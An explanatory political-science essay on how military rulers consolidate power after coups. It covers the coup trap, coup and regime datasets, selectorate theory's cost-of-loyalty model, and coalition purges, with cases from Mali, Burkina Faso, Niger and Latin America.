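# Consolidating Power After a Successful Coup

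## What a new ruling group must secure after a coup

A coup d'état is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting executive. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026), a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, shows that soldiers lead most coups, civilians lead only a few, and high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders. A junta is a group of officers who rule together after a military coup. Consolidation is the process by which new rulers secure their control against rivals, officials and the population.

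Seizing power can take a single night. It requires surprise, enough troops for a handful of buildings in the capital, and an army that otherwise stands aside for a few hours. Holding power requires the daily work of thousands of people, most of whom had no part in the plot. The early weeks also tend to be confused. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) describes most new military governments as so loosely organised that even the participants don't know how they will make decisions or enforce them.

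### What the new rulers depend on

New rulers depend on their partners and the officers below them, on the officials who run the state, on the population, and on money.

A new ruling group most urgently needs to secure its partners and junior officers, because they have the guns. Geddes and colleagues point out that any officer with a few hundred troops could in principle remove the leader. He therefore keeps his post only while other officers accept him. Even a junta whose members agree on everything can face a revolt by junior officers and soldiers. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had commanded the presidential guard, took power in 2023. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought his loyalists across the capital, Niamey, for several hours. State media reported "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). In allAfrica's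 *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou points to junior officers and frontline troops, who bear the losses in a war against jihadist insurgents and have little say in how the generals fight it. The year before, soldiers at the Termit garrison had mutinied over poor living conditions and missing supplies, and had detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

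A new ruling group needs the cooperation of officials because a few dozen officers cannot collect taxes, run courts and police provincial towns by themselves. Geddes, Wright and Frantz note in *How Dictatorships Work* that after a seizure of power, the bureaucracy, courts and police are often staffed by people the previous rulers hired. Replacing them with officers does not guarantee obedience either. After the 1973 coup in Chile, the officers who administered the regions were also responsible for dealing with domestic "enemies". Some commanders killed many civilians they took for leftists. Others kept to the old legal norms and treated prisoners humanely, and a few resisted a mission that General Augusto Pinochet sent to impose a harder line. The junta eventually transferred responsibility for these "enemies" from the regular military to a central security service.

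New rulers do not need public approval, but they do need protests to stay small enough for the police to handle. A larger crowd forces a ruler to ask soldiers to shoot, and officers fear that their men will refuse. Sudan's Omar al-Bashir took power by coup in 1989 and lost it in 2019 after protests, according to TRT World's *1950 to 2023* (2023). Organised civilian support seems to help. Regimes whose military founders later created a party lasted on average three times as long as those in which military rulers had no civilian party, according to Geddes and colleagues. Some of that gap may exist because rulers who already feel secure have more time to build a party.

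A new ruling group needs money to pay soldiers and clerks and to give its partners the share of the spoils they expect, often just as foreign governments are cutting the country off. After the coup in Mali, the regional bloc, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), imposed sanctions. The coup leaders later put forward a new electoral law and a two-year plan for a return to democracy, and in response ECOWAS lifted some of the sanctions in 2022.

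### Why promises between coup-makers are hard to believe

Suppose two officers have just carried out a coup together. Colonel A heads the new government, and General B commands the armoured brigade outside the capital. A promises B the defence ministry and a say in every major decision, and B promises to keep his tanks where they are. Both would do better under this bargain than in a fight.

But A now controls appointments. If he has six months to put his friends in charge of the other garrisons, he can then dismiss B at little risk and keep B's share. B can foresee this, so he has a reason to strike first, while he still has the brigade. A can foresee that too, so he has a reason to dismiss B sooner. Neither man has to be unusually greedy for this to happen, because no court or police force stands above them to punish the one who breaks his word. This is a commitment problem, in which nobody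 believes a promise because the person who makes it will later gain by breaking it.

Geddes and colleagues list several partial remedies. The leader can retire from active duty, which limits his power over other officers' careers. He can also hand ministries and the security services to his partners, so that they keep some means of hurting him. Both steps make his promise to share power more believable by making it riskier to break.

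A brigade commander's promise to support the new leader is more reliable in a disciplined army, where he can speak for his whole brigade. In an army split by ethnic or personal rivalries, he can be sincere and one of his captains can still lead troops against the palace. The leader then gets less in return for sharing power, so he has less reason to consult anyone. He may enlarge the ruling committee to spread the spoils more widely, or build up civilian supporters who can offset the army.

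The same difficulty arose between Mali's junta and outsiders. In 2025, three years after the two-year plan, the country's leaders received a renewable five-year term without elections, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). By then ECOWAS had given up part of its leverage.

### Where a new regime can end up

Entrenchment under one leader means one man decides policy and appointments without needing other officers' consent. Idi Amin of Uganda had many fellow officers murdered, and those who kept key positions had little influence on basic decisions.

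Under lasting collective rule, the officers keep real influence. The best evidence of this is that they can enforce term limits and manage the succession. Brazil's officers did both between 1964 and 1985, negotiating over a new president every few years.

A counter-coup is a coup against rulers who themselves took power by coup. In Burkina Faso in September 2022, for example, Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Paul-Henri Damiba, who had also taken power by coup.

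A junta can also return power to civilians, usually by overseeing an election in which its own members do not stand. Mauritania's coup leaders did this after their 2005 coup and banned members of the military from running. The remaining possibility is civil war, in which armed groups fight the new rulers for control of the state. Powell and Thyne cautiously suggest in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) that the 1978 coup in Afghanistan set off a civil war by weakening the state.

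None of these has to be final. Mauritania had another coup in 2008.

### How researchers count coups

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne maintain one of the most widely used lists of coup attempts. They define an attempt as an open and illegal effort by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the chief executive, and they call it successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, since nobody can reliably establish what plotters wanted.

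Powell and Thyne's article lists 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. Updates had brought the list to 491 attempts by the end of 2023, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 removals by coup in the same data for 1950 to 2024, so the success rate has stayed close to one half. These totals will change, since Powell and Thyne added Niger's attempt only tentatively, on the day it happened, and announced substantial revisions to the data in the same note.

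The other large count is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, which lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Its number of successes is nearly twice Powell and Thyne's because it starts five years earlier and accepts a wider range of events. A total for coups since the war therefore means little unless the writer names the dataset.

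The biggest difference is over plots that nobody acted on, which Powell and Thyne leave out. They did not record the alleged plot for which Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000, because no one had moved against the president. Excluding such cases is sensible enough, since the press often misses plots, and governments invent them to justify arrests. To address the related problem of staged attempts, the coding appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* flags any case where the ruler is the only source of evidence and his opponents accuse him of having arranged the attempt.

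Powell and Thyne's data omit plots, however, which is a significant problem for studying consolidation. A ruler whom nobody wants to overthrow and one whose secret police catch every conspirator in the planning stage both have zero coup attempts in the data. If a protective measure works mainly by catching plotters early, researchers cannot tell from a count of attempts whether the measure worked or nobody wanted a coup. The Cline Center's data help because they include conspiracies, but governments made up some of them.

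Powell and Thyne also exclude self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers that the constitution denies him. They removed 52 such events while building the list. Their data therefore omit cases where the head of a junta strips his partners of their influence, which may be the most important event in the life of the regime.

Foreign invasions, popular uprisings and mutinies don't count as coups either. A mutiny differs from a coup in its target. When Nepalese police revolted over food rations, they challenged their officers, not the prime minister. The two can be hard to distinguish. Niger's government called the August 2026 fighting a mutiny, but Deutschlandfunk's *Angriffe im Niger* (2026) reported that the defence ministry said the rebels had attacked the presidential palace.

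### How researchers count regimes

A list of coups shows when someone took power but not what kind of rule followed. To study what followed, researchers mostly use the autocratic-regime data of Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. They define a regime as the set of basic rules, formal or informal, for choosing leaders and policies, and measure it as an unbroken run of years in which the same group controls the government under the same rules. One regime can outlast many leaders, as Communist Party rule in China has.

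Under the rules Geddes and colleagues use, an autocratic regime starts when leaders take office by some route other than a reasonably fair election or a constitutional succession to an elected leader. It also starts when an elected government restricts competition in later elections, or when the military bars a major party or dictates important policies to an elected government. It ends when the incumbents lose a competitive election and let the winner take office, when the ruling group changes the rules so that leaders come from a different group, or when a different regime replaces it by force. The election rule is deliberately strict, so although Ghana held a multiparty election in 1992, they date the end of the regime Jerry Rawlings founded to 2000, when the incumbents first lost.

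Autocracies can be classified mainly by who holds power. In a military regime, a group of officers can constrain the leader. In a dominant-party regime, a ruling party controls access to office and policy. In a personalist regime, one man has discretion over policy and personnel, whether or not he is a military officer.

Geddes and colleagues therefore class Amin as a personalist ruler, although he was a general. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland instead class a dictatorship as military whenever its leader is or was an officer. They count 1,737 country-years of military rule between 1946 and 2008, while Geddes and colleagues count 575. A military man was in charge in more than half of the country-years that Geddes and colleagues class as personalist. Any claim that "military regimes" are fragile, or quick to democratise, depends on whether the sample includes these strongmen.

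The two approaches can also classify the same coup differently. When officers removed Nigeria's military ruler Muhammadu Buhari in August 1985, Powell and Thyne recorded a successful coup. Geddes and colleagues recorded a new leader within the same regime, because power stayed with the same group. They would have recorded a new regime if the coup had shifted power to a different ethnic or regional base, or pushed civilian partners out of the inner circle. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* applies this distinction to 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006. Of these, 38 changed the regime and 40 replaced only the leader.

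### Why winning a coup predicts so little

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the new rulers hold power for at least seven days, which is a low threshold. Soldiers in Burkina Faso removed the country's leader in November 1980, November 1982, August 1983 and October 1987. All four coups met the threshold, but each of the last three overthrew the leader installed by the previous one.

Military regimes last less long than democracies or other kinds of autocracy, as Geddes and colleagues report, and most of the men who remove their leaders are fellow officers. Although soldiers control the weapons and have spent their careers in a strict hierarchy, the advantages that win a coup do not help them keep power. They can use surprise only once, and the troops who stood aside during the coup made no promise to obey afterwards. The weapons remain spread among officers who have now watched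 a small group take the state. Secrecy is also of little use in bargaining with tax officials, trade unions or foreign lenders.

How long a junta stays in power, however, is an imperfect test of its success. Officers can return to the barracks with their careers intact, and many value the unity of the army above staying in office, which helps to explain why most military regimes that collapse give way to democracy. A junta that leaves after two years may have lost control, or it may never have meant to stay. The coup-makers' own statements are poor evidence of their intentions, because nearly all of them claim to be acting for democracy and freedom.

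## Why one successful coup is often followed by another

A country that has recently had a coup is more likely than others to have another, a pattern political scientists call the coup trap. The pattern is easy to see in any list of coups, but its cause is much less clear, because poor or war-torn countries could have repeated coups even if no coup influenced the next.

### Poverty and past coups

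The classic study, *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), used data from 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Because poverty and coups might each cause the other, Londregan and Poole estimated the two relationships together. Richer countries had far fewer coups, but a past coup raised the chance of another even after they allowed for income. They found little sign that coups slowed later growth.

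According to a summary in The Globalist that appears to describe this study, each doubling of income per head cuts the probability of a successful coup by 40 to 70%, depending on the region. A doubling would lower a 10% risk to between 3% and 6%.

A coup could therefore lead to another simply by making the country poorer. Londregan and Poole's growth results are evidence against this, but Kevin Grier, Robin Grier and Henry Moncrieff have since estimated that a successful coup lowers income per head by 10 to 12% within five years. PoliSciData, which summarises their work, lists falling investment, a weaker rule of law and more repression as the main reasons. Even if they are right, the lost income would raise the risk of another coup only slightly, and too slowly to explain a second coup within a year. Losing 10 to 12% of income would raise a 10% yearly risk of a coup to roughly 11 or 12%,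 if the relationship in The Globalist's summary also holds for small changes.

Other researchers doubt that the level of income matters much. In *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (2000), Galetovic and Sanhueza estimate that a recession raises the probability of a coup attempt in the following year by 47%, while the effect of income is weak. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État*, also found a reliable link between coups and slow growth, but none between coups and low income.

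### How one coup could lead to the next

Gassebner and colleagues write the expected value of a plot as pB + (1 − p)C, where p is the chance that the coup succeeds, B is what the plotters gain if it does, and C, a negative number, is what they suffer if it fails. Suppose an officer values success at 10, failure at −20 and staying loyal at 0. He will join only if he puts the chance of success above two thirds. At 60% the plot is worth −2 to him, and at 70% it is worth 1. A modest rise in officers' estimates of their chances can therefore lead loyal officers to join a plot.

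A successful coup might encourage another by showing officers that conspirators can recruit one another without being caught and that the rest of the army will stand aside. If that example were enough, coups should also spread across borders, since foreign officers can see it too. Gassebner and colleagues cite work by Miller and others that looked for such contagion and found none. Officers probably learn more local lessons, such as which garrison commanders stayed in their barracks and how quickly the ministries accepted the new rulers.

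A coup also weakens the rule that power changes hands lawfully. Before a coup, an officer who refuses to join a plot can appeal to the constitution and expect others to do the same. Afterwards, the ruler's own claim to office rests on having seized it. *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Lehoucq, 2026) describes an "atmosphere of crisis" in chronically unstable countries, where people widely expect an unpopular president to fall soon. That expectation can help bring the president down, since few officers want to be the last defenders of a doomed government. The weakening of the rule is hard to test, because the best evidence that officers no longer respect lawful succession is usually another coup.

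A coup also creates losers, including officers who were loyal to the old president and plotters who receive less than they expected. Many of them still command troops. The coup also brings soldiers into government, and an analysis of 150 countries over four decades published by LSE ranks military influence in government as the strongest predictor of coups, more than six times as important as the next. This doesn't show that one coup causes another, since the army may have dominated politics long before the first. The losers may need time to regroup, however. Koga argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that a coup temporarily weakens the elite's ability to coordinate against the ruler, which gives him a chance to carry out purges.

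Finally, new rulers usually have no settled rules for succession. Few juntas start out with a regular turnover of presidents like Brazil's. Under a working constitution, an ambitious politician can wait because he knows roughly when the top post will next be open. A colonel in a junta may wait forever, and he also has to worry that another colonel will seize power first.

### Do coups cause coups?

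These explanations are all plausible, but the pattern could arise even if all of them were false. Suppose that coups had no effect on later coups in a group of 100 countries, and that the annual risk of a coup was always 2% in fifty of them and 20% in the other fifty. In an average year, the low-risk countries would have one coup in total and the high-risk countries would have ten.

Ten of the 11 countries that had a coup that year are high-risk, so the group's average risk for the following year is (1 × 2% + 10 × 20%) / 11, or about 18%. The other 89 countries include 49 low-risk and 40 high-risk ones, so their average is (49 × 2% + 40 × 20%) / 89, or about 10%. An observer who did not know about the two risk levels would conclude that a coup nearly doubles the risk of another.

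In the same example, the risk of a coup seems to fade with time, even though no country becomes safer. The countries that go ten years without a coup are mostly low-risk, because few high-risk countries go that long without one, so the group's average risk is only about 4%.

The usual remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, a method called country fixed effects. In the example, this removes the false result because a high-risk country faces a 20% risk whether or not it had a coup last year. If a link with past coups remains when this method is applied to real data, lasting differences between countries cannot fully explain it.

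Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 possible causes of coups using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, which included 465 coup attempts. They ran more than three million statistical models, adding other variables in every combination of up to three. They counted a cause as robust if more than 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

In comparisons between countries in the same region, both having ever had a coup and the time since the last one passed the test. When each country was compared only with itself, having ever had a coup no longer passed. This is weak evidence against the coup trap, because a country can change from "never" to "ever" only once, which leaves little to compare. The time since the last coup still mattered when its three terms were tested together. The median p-value across models was about 0.000003, which is strong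 evidence of a link, but the average was 0.089 because the evidence was weak or absent in a minority of models.

The comparison has its own bias, which the economist Stephen Nickell described in 1981. If a country has one coup in ten years, its other nine years are quieter than its average, so the years after the coup look unusually safe even if the risk of a coup has not changed. This bias can hide a real effect in short records, but it matters less over a period as long as the one Gassebner and colleagues used.

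The timing of coups also suggests that lasting traits are not the whole explanation. In the same data, 14% of coups happened in a country that had already had one that year. A steady risk could produce that share only in countries that averaged a coup about every three years for decades. Few countries have come near that rate, so risk must rise and fall within countries.

But a rise in risk that lasts two or three years may have a cause other than the coup. A losing war or a collapsing economy could bring down one government and then its successor, and comparing a country with itself over time does not rule out causes that come and go. Gassebner and colleagues say their results show correlation, not causation. A stronger test would compare coups that narrowly succeeded with coups that narrowly failed, because luck plays a larger part in those outcomes. Even that test would measure only the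 effect of success, and not the effect of the attempt itself, because a failed coup also leaves angry officers behind and gives others the idea of trying.

So lasting differences between countries probably account for much of the coup trap, but the period after a coup is more dangerous than those differences alone would predict. The statistics can't show how much of the extra danger the coup itself creates, but looking at who carried out the second coup, and why, helps answer that.

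### Mali in 2020 and 2021, Burkina Faso in 2022

On 18 August 2020, soldiers from the Kati garrison outside Mali's capital, Bamako, detained President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta after months of protests against him. He resigned that night. The officers' spokesman said the country was sinking into chaos and insecurity, and blamed its leaders. Colonel Assimi Goïta headed the junta. The West African bloc ECOWAS demanded a civilian head of state. In September a retired colonel, Bah N'Daw, became interim president, with Goïta as vice-president.

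On 24 May 2021, nine months after the first coup, N'Daw's prime minister announced a new cabinet that left out two members of the junta, Defence Minister Sadio Camara and Security Minister Modibo Koné. Within hours, soldiers detained N'Daw and the prime minister. Goïta, the vice-president, said the two men had failed to consult him about the cabinet even though he was responsible for defence and security, and accused them of trying to sabotage the transition. He then became president.

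The men who carried out the first coup removed N'Daw, the president they had accepted nine months earlier. This was not quite a counter-coup, since N'Daw had not taken power by force. The first coup plainly contributed to the second. It had given two colonels ministries they could lose and left their allies in command of the troops, while N'Daw had the formal power of appointment but no troops of his own.

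In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew President Roch Marc Christian Kaboré on 24 January 2022. The officers justified the coup by saying that Kaboré had failed to handle the worsening jihadist insurgency and could not unite the country. On 26 September, militants ambushed a military-escorted supply convoy on its way to the besieged town of Djibo. On 30 September, Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Damiba and gave much the same reason as Damiba's officers had given in January. Traoré belonged to the movement that had brought Damiba to power, and said that Damiba had strayed from its aims and ignored proposals to reorganise the army.

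The case for a direct effect is weaker here. The insurgency began before the first coup and continued after it, so it could have brought down both Damiba and the president he overthrew. Comparing a country with itself over time does not rule out a temporary cause like this. The country's run of coups in the 1980s, long before the insurgency, also suggests a lasting high risk. Still, Damiba had justified his rule by the need to succeed in the war. As the war got worse, a captain could use the same argument against him, and the captain already knew which of his comrades had been willing to join the January coup.

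The reasons coup leaders give are not necessarily their real ones. Goïta's complaint about the constitution was also about his friends' jobs, and a captain who wants the presidency has good reason to cite the war. The dates and the soldiers' ranks are harder to misrepresent. In both Mali and Burkina Faso, the second coup came less than ten months after the first and was led by men who had taken part in the first or belonged to the movement behind it. Niger's junta lasted longer before soldiers took up arms against it in August 2026.

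### How Latin American countries got out

The record is longer in Latin America, where some countries broke the cycle. In *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap* (2014), Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán studied 18 countries across the twentieth century, using their own data on coup reports and elections. Recent coups raised the risk that a president would be overthrown. Open political competition, in which the opposition has a real chance of winning office, ended the cycle.

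In countries without open competition, a president's risk of being overthrown fell over time. In competitive ones, the risk stayed level and was much lower on average. Part of the decline may be due to sorting, as in the example above, because the weakest rulers fall early and the stronger ones remain in the data. The frequency of coups did not vary with income, inequality, growth or the president's legislative powers. The result for growth contradicts the worldwide findings.

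Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán argue that an opposition with a fair chance at the next election has less reason to call on the army. But the cause could also run the other way, since open competition can last only where officers have already stopped interfering. Gassebner and colleagues also did not find a robust link between democracy and coups worldwide. The results may differ because Gassebner and colleagues counted all attempts, while Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán modelled the overthrow of presidents. Research by Bell, which Gassebner and colleagues cite, suggests that democracy affects whether coups succeed more than whether anyone tries. In a recent example, a coup attempt in Bolivia failed in June 2024, days after President Luis Arce had dismissed the head of the armed forces, General Juan José Zúñiga (World Politics Review, *Military Coups Aren’t the Real Threat to Latin America’s Democracies*,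 2024).

Lehoucq's 2026 book extends the work to more than 320 coups between 1900 and 2014, slightly less than half of which unseated the president. He uses event history models, which estimate how the risk of an event changes over time, and reports that they correctly predict 80% of the successful coups. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, since a model that predicted a coup every year would score 100%. He does examine the false alarms and finds that many presidents who survived had governed in the same atmosphere of crisis as those who fell. Of the coups his models missed, half happened in the first decades of the century, and the rest grew out of fierce struggles between presidents and legislatures.

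Lehoucq finds that civilian-led coalitions in Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay survived attempts to overthrow them and negotiated a way out of repeated coups through elections. In Colombia's pact of 1957 and 1958, for example, the Liberal and Conservative parties, which had recently fought a civil war, agreed to alternate the presidency for 16 years and divide public offices equally. Neither party then needed officers to return it to power. Such settlements can break down. Chile and Uruguay had long periods of elected government before their armed forces took over in 1973.

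Mexico and Nicaragua ended the cycle of coups without becoming democracies. Their rulers purged rivals from the security forces and bought off or exiled civilian opponents. Mexico also solved the succession problem. From 1934 each president left after a single six-year term, so ambitious men in the ruling party had a reason to wait their turn, and the party held the presidency until 2000. In Nicaragua the Somoza family kept control for more than four decades, until an armed revolution drove it out in 1979.

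## How many supporters a ruler needs

A new ruler cannot reward everyone who might overthrow him, so he has to work out whose support he needs and what he must give them in return. The people closest to him matter most. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites Milan Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. The best-known theory of how rulers keep those close to them loyal is selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

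### The selectorate and the winning coalition

The selectorate, S, is everyone who could in principle be among the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support he must keep to stay in power. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, but after a coup it may be only the officers who command troops.

W is the minimum number of supporters a ruler needs, which can differ from the number of people who like him. If a general needs four of six garrison commanders to hold the capital, W is 4, however many other officers admire him. Anything that lets him hold the capital with fewer people, such as a new guard unit or a machine that does soldiers' work, lowers W.

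Rulers reward supporters with a mixture of private and public goods. Private goods, such as import monopolies and bribes, go only to people the ruler chooses, while public goods, such as the rule of law, benefit everyone. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a ruler who could spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs only ten supporters, he can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs more than 50, each one's share falls below $20, and they will prefer the public good. On this account, a small junta neglects courts and clinics because bribes are a cheaper way to satisfy the few people it depends on.

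### What loyalty costs

The price of loyalty is easiest to see when the ruler hands out only private goods. Each year the state has revenue R. The ruler pays x to each of his W supporters and keeps the rest. Supporters value money next year at a fraction d of money now, which economists call the discount factor. If d is 0.9, a payment of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today.

A challenger now tries to win over one of the supporters. He can offer at most all of the first year's revenue, divided among the W people who bring him to power, or R/W each. He can't credibly promise to keep them afterwards, because once in office he will fill his coalition with the people he gets on with best, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. There are S candidates for W places, so a defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S.

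A supporter who stays loyal receives x every year, which is worth x/(1 − d) in total. A defector receives R/W at once and then has a W/S chance of being paid x every year from the next year on, because the new ruler will face the same problem and pay the same price. The ruler pays just enough to make the two options equal:

x/(1 − d) = R/W + (W/S) × dx/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and collecting the terms in x gives:

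x = (R/W) × (1 − d)/(1 − dW/S)

The total cost is W times x. The table shows the results for a revenue of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Total cost | Pay per supporter | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 182 | 0.36 | 818 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 110 | 1.10 | 890 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 101 | 10.09 | 899 |
| 10 | 20 | 182 | 18.18 | 818 |

With 100 supporters, the challenger can offer each of them 10, about nine times what the ruler pays in a year. The ruler still keeps them because a defector has only a one-in-ten chance of being paid again, which is why a small W/S makes supporters loyal.

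The result also depends on supporters' patience. If d falls to 0.5, the cost of 100 supporters rises from 110 to 526, because the challenger's immediate payment counts for more. This is probably a serious problem in the first months after a coup, because officers who doubt that any government will last a year have good reason to prefer cash now.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that supporters are equally useful, are paid equally, and care only about money. It also assumes that the challenger would control the same revenue as the ruler and must assemble W supporters, including at least one of the ruler's. The formula applies only when W is at most about half of S. Above that, the ruler does better by denying the challenger a coalition than by maintaining a full coalition of his own.

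Two further assumptions matter especially for coups. Supporters in the model face no penalty for backing a challenger who loses, whereas real plotters risk prison or death. That risk should let a ruler pay his supporters less than the formula implies. The ruler in the model also always survives, because he can always afford to pay them enough. The model therefore shows how much he must spend to survive, but it cannot predict when a coup will happen. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can only suggest that the money a ruler keeps is a reserve he can spend on his supporters in a crisis.

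### Why the coalition shrinks after a seizure

People who help a ruler into office are often not those he would choose to keep. He recruits them because they command a useful battalion or the guard at the radio station. Once he is in power, he learns whom he can trust and replaces some of the others. This would happen even if the number of supporters he needs (W) stayed the same.

He also gains from reducing W, the number of essential supporters. In the table, cutting it from 500 to 100 saves him 72 a year. But each remaining supporter costs three times as much, because a challenger also needs fewer people and can divide the same revenue among them. The challenger's best offer rises from 2 to 10 per person, and the ruler has to raise pay in response. Supporters who expect to survive a purge therefore have a reason to back it.

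Cutting the number of supporters from 100 to ten saves only another 9, because the cost never falls below R(1 − d), which is 100 here. Saving money is by itself a weak reason to purge so deeply, so rulers who do it are more likely to be afraid of the people they remove.

A ruler can also pay his supporters less by enlarging the selectorate. In the last two rows of the table, he needs ten supporters. If he draws them from a pool of 20 senior officers, each has an even chance of a place under the next ruler, and together they cost 182. If he draws them from a pool of 1,000, they cost 101. A ruler therefore benefits from a mass party or from promoting junior officers, since both create possible replacements for his existing partners, who lose as a result. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, leaders would most like an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, where a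 small coalition is drawn from almost the whole population.

The size of the winning coalition relative to the selectorate may explain why military regimes are short-lived even though they depend on few people. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that autocrats last about twice as long in office as democratic leaders on average, and selectorate theory attributes this to small coalitions. A junta whose members all come from a small circle of senior officers also has a small coalition, but that coalition is a large share of the selectorate, so its members can defect at less risk.

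The theory also implies that a small-coalition ruler is weakest at the start. The formula assumes that he is certain to keep his current supporters, but in the first months he is still deciding whom to trust, and they know it. If each of 100 supporters thinks he has only an even chance of being kept, and pay stays the same in later years, the cost is 217 instead of 110. If they thought their chances were no better than under the challenger, the ruler would have to spend the entire 1,000. As he settles on his supporters, they fear exclusion less and the cost falls. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe that autocrats who survive the first few years typically stay for a long time, though some of that pattern may be sorting, as with Latin America's presidents.

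### Which partners get expelled

Selectorate theory treats all supporters as equals, so it cannot predict which of them a purge will remove. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin 2006), published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, gives each member of a ruling group a fixed strength, such as the number of troops he commands. In the model, any members who together hold more than half of the group's strength can expel the rest permanently, and nobody can make a binding promise not to expel a partner later.

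Suppose Officers 3, 4 and 5 have strengths equal to their numbers. Any two hold more than half the total strength, so they could expel the third. But if Officers 3 and 4 expelled Officer 5, Officer 4 would hold more than half of the remaining strength and could expel Officer 3. Officer 3 foresees this and refuses to take part. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay without having to trust one another.

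If a fourth officer with a strength of 6 joins, the total rises to 18, of which the first three hold 12. They expel Officer 6, the strongest man in the junta, because together they can outmatch him and they know they will be safe with one another afterwards.

Officer 6 could propose a different trio, since any three of the four would be stable, but the others would reject it. In the model, partners divide the spoils in proportion to their strength, so each officer gets a larger share with weaker partners. Officer 3 would receive 25% alongside Officers 4 and 5, but only 23% alongside Officers 4 and 6. Officers 4 and 5 also do best in the original trio.

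Two-person juntas should be especially fragile, because the stronger member can expel the weaker unless they are equally powerful. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones, but they deduce this from their model, not from a count of real juntas.

The model also shows why a ruler cannot always keep shrinking his coalition. His partners may refuse to help with a purge that would leave them exposed to the next one. This protection depends on the balance of strength among them. If Officer 3 died, Officer 5 could expel Officer 4, so Officer 4 has a reason to protect a colleague weaker than himself. If Officer 5's strength grew past 7, he would be stronger than the other two combined, so both have a reason to resist even gradual power grabs.

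Real officers know much less about one another. They can misjudge how many troops will follow a colleague, and an attempted expulsion can turn into a gun battle that either side might win. Egorov and Sonin warn against treating such games as descriptions of actual dictatorships, but they cite work by Newson and Trebbi that is at least consistent with the model. It suggests that a balance between factions, none able to defeat the others, is common in autocracies.

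### Threats from inside and outside the coalition

In the original selectorate model, the only threat to a leader is a rival who works within the existing rules. A new ruler may also face a coup, or an uprising by people who have no say in choosing leaders. In *Political Succession*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017) add both dangers to the theory, along with shocks to the leader's health, the economy and government revenue. They ask which of four responses best helps the leader stay in power: purges, democratisation, more public goods or more private benefits.

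These responses can conflict. A purge removes potential coup-makers, but it also shrinks the coalition, which gives the ruler less reason to provide public goods, the only benefits most of the population receives. Democratisation or better public services may reduce unrest, but democratisation increases the number of people he must satisfy, and spending on services leaves less money for officers. A ruler who fears a coup and a popular uprising equally has no safe choice, and may have to guess which will come first.

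Shocks matter partly because loyalty depends on future pay. If everyone knows a ruler is seriously ill, he cannot offer his supporters many more years of income, so a challenger's immediate payment becomes more attractive. A fall in revenue can leave him unable to pay what he has promised. His reserve helps with both problems until it runs out.

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, an earlier extension of the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith consider whether a ruler facing revolution will make concessions or restrict freedom of assembly and information. They find that the choice depends partly on where his revenue comes from, probably because people need to meet and share information to do business as well as to organise protests. A government that taxes their work loses income when it restricts those freedoms, while one that relies on oil revenue loses much less.

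Leaders also seem to provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power, and to give a larger share of rewards in private form (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita 2023, *Political Life Cycles*). This fits the idea that supporters need smaller rewards to stay loyal once they feel secure. In the paper, time in power had a smaller effect than coalition size, but that comparison depends on whether researchers can measure coalition size at all.

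### Can anyone measure a winning coalition?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built an index of W, the size of the winning coalition, from existing ratings of political systems because nobody has a list of each ruler's essential supporters. The ratings cover regime type, how openly and competitively a country chooses its chief executive, and how competitive its politics is. Their index of S, the size of the selectorate, uses a rating of how the country selects its legislature. Using these indices, they found that countries with larger winning coalitions had higher incomes, faster growth, better public health and less corruption.

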